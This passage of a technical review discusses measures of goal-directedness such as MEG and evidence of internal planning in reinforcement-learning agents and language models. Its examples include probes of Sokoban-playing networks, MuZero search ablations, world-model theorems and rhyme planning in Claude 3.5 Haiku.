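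| ε | Score for the known goal | Score for an unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the policy becomes more random, as they should. But the score for the known goal is already very low at ε = 0.1, although an optimal policy scores 37.8. This is probably because MEG models an agent with a high β as almost never making a serious mistake, such as stepping onto the cliff. The tested policies make serious and harmless mistakes equally often, so only a low β fits their poor results, and a low β predicts their other moves badly. The neural network can instead find a goal under which the mistakes are less serious. *Agents and Devices* would probably give these policies higher scores,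 because it assumes errors of exactly this kind.

The second experiment used optimal policies and expanded the goal from one square to four along the top row and the right-hand column.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the known goal | Score for an unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The score for the known goal halves as the goal becomes easier, though it rises slightly between three squares and four. MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies do well when the goal is larger, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The score for an unknown goal stays between 32 and 36. Even when there are four goal squares, the optimal policy heads for the nearest ones, so a reward for only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the true reward does.

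With a single goal square, the unknown-goal score is lower than the known-goal score. This should be impossible if the class of goals includes the true one, because the observer takes the maximum score over the class. The neural network's search can miss the best goal, so it gives only a lower bound on that maximum.

### Demanding goals and deep search

The experiment varies how demanding the goal is, but a larger goal may also be a little closer to the start. The combination lock separates the two. In a deterministic task that the agent either wins or loses, a policy that always wins has a score of

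MEG = −ln(the share of all action sequences that win)

This follows because the most random way of always winning is to choose evenly among the winning sequences. A lock with 20 binary entries has one winning sequence out of 1,048,576, so opening it scores 20 × ln 2, or 13.9. If the last ten entries don't matter but the lock still opens only after the twentieth, 1,024 sequences win and the score halves to 6.9. A search that assigns zero value to the states where it stops must still look 20 steps ahead to choose the first entry.

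Lookahead can also change while the score stays the same. Potential-based shaping adds the same constant to every sequence's total reward, which doesn't affect MEG, so the lock has a score of 13.9 with or without shaping. But shaping with the optimal value function cuts the lookahead from 20 steps to one. The score depends on what the goal demands, regardless of when the reward arrives.

MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem with a similar consequence. If a system's decisions affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate state, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate state as towards the distant outcome. They conclude that an observer doesn't have to look arbitrarily far into the future for evidence of a distant goal, because an agent with a goal for next week also appears to have one for tomorrow. But the observer can't tell from a high score for tomorrow's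 goal whether the agent is really pursuing next week's.

### The observer's choices

The most common objection to these measures is that the result depends on what the observer chooses to consider. A small calculation shows how much this can matter in *Agents and Devices*. A triangle moves ten steps in a straight line towards one of four balloons, and each step is the single best move towards it. The agent description gives this path a probability of about 1/44 and the device description gives it 1/286, so the probability that the system is an agent is 87%. If there are 100 balloons in various directions and only one fits the path, the path's probability under the agent description falls to 1/1,100, and the probability that the system is an agent falls to 21%.

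Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer is relative to the observer, and they use the phrase "relative definition" in their paper's title. They also point out that a good prior matters less as evidence accumulates. In the example with 100 balloons, the probability rises from 21% after ten steps to 64% after thirty.

That reply works only for some priors. Suppose the observer assumes that a device has one default move in each situation and occasionally departs from it, just as an agent occasionally departs from its best move. With four balloons, "keep going right" and "go to the magenta balloon" then predict the path equally well, so the probability stays at 50% however far the triangle travels. More evidence can't distinguish between two descriptions that make the same predictions, so the choice between them depends on the prior.

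The list of goals can be incomplete too. The path that turned at every wall looked like a device partly because "avoid walls" was not among the goals. Similarly, MEG can be misleadingly low if the observer does not measure what the system is trying to affect. MacDermott and colleagues respond that a score is evidence about particular variables, and that a lack of evidence for goals does not mean the system has none.

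Kosoy's measure covers every computable goal, so it does not rely on a list of goals that may be incomplete. The only arbitrary choice left is the computer used to define K, which can change the score by only a limited amount. A change of a few hundred bits would matter little for a policy that takes millions of bits to describe, but it could reverse the conclusion for one that takes 500.

All three measures also require someone to decide where the system ends. A thermostat might be only the switch, or the switch and the heater, and its inputs and outputs depend on which we choose. Kosoy raises the same question about people, whose outputs might be muscle contractions or the electrical activity of their neurons. Kosoy hopes that a physical theory of which computations the universe is running will settle the question, but this part of the programme is still speculative.

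### Computing the scores

Kosoy's formula can't be evaluated exactly, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity and on a search through infinitely many goals. It is also hard to approximate. A compression program can show that a policy has a short description, but establishing a high score requires proving that no short program does as well, and there is no general method for doing so. Xu and Rivera cite the difficulty of computing such definitions as a reason to train classifiers instead.

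The most general form of *Agents and Devices* has the same problem. Its experiments avoided this by using four goals and a simple family of devices. MEG is more practical, since the CliffWorld experiments ran on a laptop. But an observer must be able to run different policies in the environment to calculate it, so recorded behaviour alone is not enough. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be intractable in large problems, and they did not test it on any.

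### Behaviour and internal mechanism

A third objection is that these measures do not depend on how a system works. In the corridor, a stored table and a planner behave identically, so both get the same score. Anyone who accepts Dennett's view would consider this intentional.

The difference matters once conditions change. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG measures prediction only in the situations the policy encounters. Two almost identical policies can have very different scores if different actions at the start lead them to spend their time in different places. A goal may also fit the behaviour by coincidence. In the corridor, "reach the prize" and "reach the right-hand end" predict the same moves until someone moves the prize.

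One remedy is to include such changes in the test. MacDermott and colleagues build on an earlier method by Kenton and colleagues, which identifies agents as systems that adapt when the consequences of their actions change. If the planner learns that the prize has moved, the test would distinguish it from the table, but not from a larger table with an entry for every position of the prize.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that understanding the algorithm a neural network has learned could identify its goal more reliably than observing its behaviour, though they considered such methods immature in 2024. They also propose combining the two approaches by measuring MEG for goals defined by a network's internal states.

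## Whether training on sparse rewards produces internal planning

A stored table and a planner can behave identically, so researchers must examine how a trained system computes its actions to tell whether it plans. This is difficult in a neural network because nobody wrote its algorithm. Training adjusts many numbers until the network performs well, and researchers have to work out afterwards what those numbers do.

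### Signs of internal planning

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Thomas Bush and colleagues, counts an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the results.

If a network forms plans, researchers should be able to read its future steps from its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. They look for these steps with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations and predicts, for example, where the agent will be five moves later. A correct prediction is evidence of planning only if the probe does better with the activations than with the raw observation. An agent in cell 3 of the corridor that follows the rule "go right" will be in cell 8 five moves later, and a probe could learn this from the cell number alone.

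Even then, the network may hold information about the future without using it. To check, researchers change the activations to represent a different route and see whether the agent follows it. Changing a later step in the route is more informative, because it tests whether the agent adjusts its earlier moves to fit. Changing only the next move is a poor test, because every network has to represent its next move somewhere, whether or not it plans.

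Playing better with more time to compute is also an ambiguous sign of planning. A planner should improve with extra time, whereas a stored table gives the same answer however long the agent waits. But some networks pass information across a board one square at a time, so extra time may only let them process the whole board. That process could itself be planning, though, since one way to plan a route is to spread distances outwards from a target.

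### Sokoban and its reward

Most of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and can make the level unsolvable. A program generates the levels, so researchers can test a network on levels it wasn't trained on.

Sokoban looks like a task with a sparse reward, but the usual version pays for partial success as well:

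| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each step | −0.01 |
| Pushing a box onto a target | +1 |
| Pushing a box off a target | −1 |
| Getting all four boxes onto targets | +10 |

Solving a level in 50 moves without pushing any box off a target earns 4 + 10 − 0.5 = 13.5. The reward is sparse by Molinghen and Lenaerts' definition, because the base reward is −0.01 and few transitions give more. But the agent still receives a signal for each box.

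The box rewards resemble potential-based shaping, with the number of boxes on targets as the potential. The main difference is that an agent keeps these rewards when an episode ends, even if it has not solved the level, so they can act like the side prize in the fork. Pushing a box onto the nearest target gives a reward of 1 immediately, but if that box blocks the last one, the agent can get at most 3 from the boxes and misses the 10 for solving the level.

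### Planning-like behaviour without an explicit model

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) to play Sokoban. Its stacked layers keep a memory for each square of the board, and the network runs the whole stack several times before each move. The best-performing version has three layers and runs them three times. The researchers gave the network no model of the game and no search procedure, and trained it with a standard method that adjusts a policy according to the rewards it earns.

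They compared it with other networks on levels that none of them had trained on:

| Network | Built-in structure for planning | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | None | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep network without memory | None | 14% | 96% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | None | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates possible futures | 21% | 84% |
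| LSTM without a grid-shaped memory | None | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Tree of possible actions | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Repeated value updates | 12% | 56% |

The networks with a planning procedure in their design did worse than most of the others. (I2A's original developers had reported 90%, under somewhat different training conditions.)

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from few examples, and benefit from extra thinking time. With only 10,000 training levels, DRC's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for a smaller version with one layer run once. When the researchers added boxes, up to seven in all, performance fell by 3.5% for the larger version and 18.5% for the smaller one.

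These results rule out a memorised list of boards, but they don't establish planning. The rule "go right" also works in corridors of any length without search or planning.

To test the effect of thinking time, the researchers made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. DRC then solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels, while the LSTM without a grid-shaped memory did not improve. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) repeated the training and found that the benefit of waiting emerged within the first 70 million training steps. The benefit then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, probably because the agent had learned to solve more of the medium levels without the pause.

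Explicit search still solved more of the hardest puzzles. A nine-layer DRC solved 80% of them in less than 48 minutes, whereas a tree search guided by a much smaller DRC solved 94% in ten hours.

### Reading the agent's plan

Bush and colleagues trained their own three-layer DRC for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of new levels. They guessed that it might plan by marking squares on the board, and looked for two kinds of mark. One gives the direction from which the agent will next enter a square, and the other gives the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Either mark can also have the value "never".

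The researchers trained probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. Each probe received only the 32 activations that one layer holds for one square. They scored the probes with F1, which is 1 when a classifier finds every case of a class and has no false positives. In the middle layer, probes for box pushes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. Probes given only the contents of the square, instead of activations, scored between 0 and 0.31.

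That comparison was a weak test, because one square of the board contains little information about where a box will go. When both kinds of probe were given a three-by-three patch, those using the activations scored about 0.93 to 0.94, and those using the board scored about 0.40 to 0.42. The network had therefore gathered information from elsewhere on the board and stored it at the relevant square.

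The marks usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In the examples shown, the agent extended some paths forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and it extended several at the same time. It also dropped blocked routes and sometimes reassigned a box to a different target. When the researchers made it wait for five steps, which gave it fifteen extra runs through its layers, the marks predicted its later actions more accurately.

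The plan is stored as directions of movement across the board rather than as a list of moves. Probes predicting the agent's action a given number of steps ahead, up to ten, did only slightly better with the network's activations than with the board. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a later analysis of a DRC trained on Sokoban, found that some of the network's channels directly represent the tendency of the agent or a box to move in a particular direction.

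### Changing the plan

A probe learns a list of 32 numbers for each direction and for "never". Bush and colleagues could set the agent's plan for a square to any of these options by adding the matching list to the square's activations. They tested this on 400 levels, each with a short solution and a long one. Half the levels had two routes for the agent, and the other half had two routes for a box.

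The agent normally took the short route. The researchers wrote "never" on squares along it and put a single arrow at the start of the long route. As a control, they added random lists of a similar size. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by taking the long route.

| Layer changed | Agent's route, learned marks | Agent's route, random lists | Box's route, learned marks | Box's route, random lists |
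|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random lists succeeded surprisingly often, so disturbing the network is sometimes enough to change the agent's route. But the learned marks worked much better in every layer. The researchers wrote only one arrow of the long route, and in the examples they show, the agent filled in the rest of its plan to match. A network that stored only its next move would not do this.

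There is good evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which the agent appears to detect that a route won't work. A network could abandon blocked routes by following a fairly simple local rule, without comparing the long-term results of complete plans. Whether that counts as evaluation depends on how strictly one defines the term.

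Planning of this kind doesn't seem to require DRC's repeated computation. Bush and colleagues found similar marks in a ResNet, which computes each move in a single pass through 24 blocks. The marks for boxes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and the marks for the agent up to about the sixteenth. The network may first work out where the boxes should go and then how the agent should move them. Bush and colleagues call these results preliminary and leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

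### Whether the reward produced the plan

These studies show that a network can learn to plan when part of its reward depends on a distant event. None of them varied the reward while keeping the levels the same, so they don't show that sparsity caused the planning.

The variety of the levels is a more likely cause of internal planning than sparse rewards. Suppose researchers shaped Sokoban's reward with the optimal value function, so that the best move in each position earned the highest reward. The agent would receive that reward only after moving, so on a new board it would still have to work out which move was best. On a difficult board, this might take the same calculation as before. The dense reward would make training easier but wouldn't simplify the trained network's task.

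A very sparse reward could even prevent planning from developing. If the game rewarded only completed levels, an untrained agent might almost never receive a reward. Guez and colleagues found a related problem: networks trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of their training levels than networks trained on more levels did of theirs. The researchers suspect that a larger collection contains enough easy levels for the agent to learn from before it reaches the hard ones.

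Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a DRC trained on MiniPacman, a small maze game. In the version Guez and colleagues used, the player gets a reward of 1 for each piece of food, 2 for a power pill and 5 for eating a ghost, so rewards are frequent. If the evidence is correct, internal planning doesn't depend on a sparse reward. The single-goal robots learned from even sparser feedback than Sokoban gives, but did not search with a model before acting.

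A direct test would train identical networks on the same Sokoban levels with three different rewards: one that rewards only completion, the usual reward, and one that rewards progress on every move. The researchers would then compare networks that solve the same share of new levels, because a stronger player might have clearer plans whatever its reward. If sparsity itself matters, the network trained only on completion should have marks of a plan that are easier to read, and changing those marks should have larger effects.

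### How much deep search contributes

Researchers can measure the value of planning in an agent with a built-in search procedure by switching the search off. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, did this with MuZero, which learns a model and searches with it. They used eight tasks, including Sokoban, two Atari games, 9x9 Go, and three tasks that require moving a simulated body.

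MuZero searches to choose actions, both during learning and in the final test, and it also trains its policy to imitate the results of its searches. The researchers limited some of these uses to one step of lookahead or replaced the search with the policy alone. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network scores 0% and the complete system scores 100%.

| Where MuZero searched deeply | Median score |
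|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7% |
| To produce training targets for the policy | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and to choose actions in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. A policy that had learned from deep searches kept about 90% of the full score when it acted without searching. In further tests on the tasks other than Go, switching off search in a trained MuZero lowered its score by 7.4 percentage points.

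Searches during training did not have to be deep either. The researchers limited them to one, two, three or five steps, or set no limit. Depth made little difference in most tasks, and two steps gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. This agrees with the BRIDGE experiments, in which shallow lookahead was enough for many standard benchmarks.

In the final test, only Go and Acrobot, where a jointed pendulum has to swing itself upright, benefited strongly from search. Both have sparse rewards. Go is won or lost at the end, and the study used the sparse version of Acrobot. This is the study's best support for a link between sparsity and decision-time planning, but two tasks out of eight are not much evidence. Other features of the tasks could also explain the benefit, since Go has an opponent and a small mistake in balancing a pendulum can be hard to correct. Sokoban gained little from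 search, despite its large reward for completion.

More search sometimes lowered scores. With 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the number used in training. Errors in the learned model probably accumulated over long simulations, as they seem to have done in the later *HaM-World* experiments.

Hamrick and colleagues then replaced MuZero's search with one that ignored the policy's suggestions and tried the available actions in order. Performance collapsed, even with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model. The value estimates were unreliable for actions that the policy rarely chose, because the agent had little experience of what followed them. The researchers warn that any planner that relies on learned values without a policy to guide it will have this problem when rewards are sparse. A short search finds no rewards to add up in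 that setting, so its result depends almost entirely on the value estimates.

A task may require planning even if search adds little in the final test. MuZero's policy network may have learned to do some of the work of a search internally, as DRC apparently did in Sokoban. The experiment measures what explicit search adds to such a network.

### When an agent must have a world model

Planning requires predicting what actions will do. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that agents with a broad enough range of abilities must have learned to make such predictions, however they were trained.

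The theorem applies to an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. The environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that don't change. The agent can see the whole state and can get from any state to any other. The setup has no reward function because the theorem concerns what the agent can do, not how it learned to do it.

A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then press the switch", and its depth n is the number of subgoals. A goal can also include two sequences, in which case the agent succeeds by completing either one. The agent's failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, the agent's chance of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least 90% of the best agent's chance.

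Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. The theorem states that an observer can calculate an estimate of P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition that happens half the time, this gives the following limits:

| Depth of goals | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
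| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must contain an accurate model if it does so for sufficiently deep goals. The requirement is looser for rare events. When P is 0.01, δ is 0.5 and the depth is 101, the error limit is about 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent's model may treat the transition as impossible.

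An agent's choices can reveal a probability. Suppose pressing a button lights a lamp with probability 0.7. The observer has the agent bet, with its first action, on whether the lamp will light at most k times in 100 presses or more than k times. A competent agent bets on "more than k" when k is small and switches to "at most k" when k reaches about 70. Dividing this switching point by 100 gives an estimate of the probability. More presses make the estimate more precise, just as more tosses do for a coin's bias. A less competent agent may choose wrongly when the two bets are almost equally good, which makes the switching point less clear.

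The formula gives no limit when n is 1. Richens and colleagues therefore prove a separate result for myopic agents, whose goals concern only the next state. An observer can learn nothing definite about the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is perfect. If a perfect agent presses the left button to light the lamp, that button must be at least as likely to work as the right one, but the chances could be 2% and 1% or 90% and 80%.

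### Why one sparse reward is not enough

Success at a single distant goal doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Suppose each move in the corridor now succeeds with some probability and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. "Go right" is the best rule whether that probability is 30% or 100%, so an observer can't work out the probability from the rule.

Being able to reach any single cell on request doesn't require a model either, because the agent would walk towards the cell it was given whatever the chance that a step succeeds. Such goals lie many steps away but have a depth of one, so neither theorem covers them. Competence at goals with several parts does require a model, especially when the agent has to choose between uncertain alternatives.

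Each of the theorem's goals is like a sparse reward, since the agent either achieves it or doesn't. But the conclusion depends on how many of these goals the agent can achieve and how deep they are. According to Richens and colleagues, the proof requires competence at only n suitably chosen goals, so a fairly small set can be enough. Training on one sparse reward does not guarantee that the agent can achieve any of the other goals.

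The test of the method used a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and those with longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the depth of goals that the agent could handle with a low average failure rate.

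Having a world model is also different from searching it. The theorem proves only that the information is present in the agent's policy, and Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses the information to plan. An observer could extract the transition probabilities even if the policy were a table with a row for every goal and history, although the agent would only look up rows and do no search.

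### Language models that learn from every word

Language model pretraining uses a dense loss, which scores the model's prediction of every token. This loss seems not to reward planning beyond the next token.

As in the Llama-2-7B experiment, the model's current prediction can't make later words easier to predict, but anticipating those words can still improve its predictions. People often write the middle of a line with its ending in mind, so guessing the ending helps to predict the middle. The model can also reuse calculations from earlier in the text, so an error on a later word can train it to start preparing for that word earlier.

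Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found what looks like planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". To trace how it chose the word, they built a substitute for part of the network from 30 million features, units that often correspond to recognisable ideas.

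The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, but features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They then suppressed both features in the original model and activated one for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the probability of the final word, but only when they did it at the line break. They also report that the planned word affected how the model composed the rest of the line.

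This result meets two of the tests for internal planning, because the researchers could read a future word in the model and changing that word changed the outcome. Two candidate words were active at once, which is consistent with a choice between alternatives but doesn't show how the model compared them. The planning covers only one seven-word line, so it provides little evidence about longer tasks.

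Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the features they used may have missed its plans. They also estimate that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to present cases where it worked. The result shows that this model can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does.

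The case suggests, but can't prove, that dense training can produce lookahead, because Claude also had other training. Fortune (2025) describes such models as "initially trained" to predict the next word. Developers then usually train them further, partly with feedback on whole answers, and a poem that rhymes may well earn better feedback than one that doesn't. Researchers could tell which training produced the lookahead by repeating the experiment on a copy of the model saved before the later training.

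### Rewarding only the final answer

Some later training uses a sparse reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a 500-token solution can receive a single reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

Rewarding only a correct final answer would present an untrained language model with a combination lock. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of writing even a short solution at random is practically zero. A pretrained model has much better odds because it has already learned from a great deal of text. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it solves the problem in 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of attempts. At 90% per step, it would succeed about 35% of the time. In the 80% case, getting the first step right raises its chance of success to about 13%, while getting it wrong lowers that chance to zero if the mistake is fatal.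 A moderate number of attempts will reveal this difference, so the model can learn from the final answer without searching ahead.

The same reward could still encourage the model to plan in writing, because it reinforces whatever leads to a correct answer, including trying an approach, noticing that it fails and starting again. Bush and colleagues compare the way their Sokoban agent revises its plans with the way DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, corrects itself in its written reasoning.

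The resemblance suggests planning, but the written text alone is weak evidence of it. To apply the Sokoban tests, researchers would have to change a step in the reasoning and check whether the model's later steps and answer change to match. The reward may also have strengthened an existing habit of self-correction rather than created it, as one explanation of the coin-toss experiments with Qwen proposes, since models first learn from text in which people correct themselves.

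To isolate the effect of sparsity, researchers would need to train two copies of one model on the same problems. One copy would receive a reward for the final answer, and the other would receive the same total divided among the correct steps. Researchers would have to compare the copies when both could solve the same number of problems, since feedback on each step may simply teach a model faster. They could then test both copies for planned words or intermediate results, and measure how much each gains from writing a longer solution.
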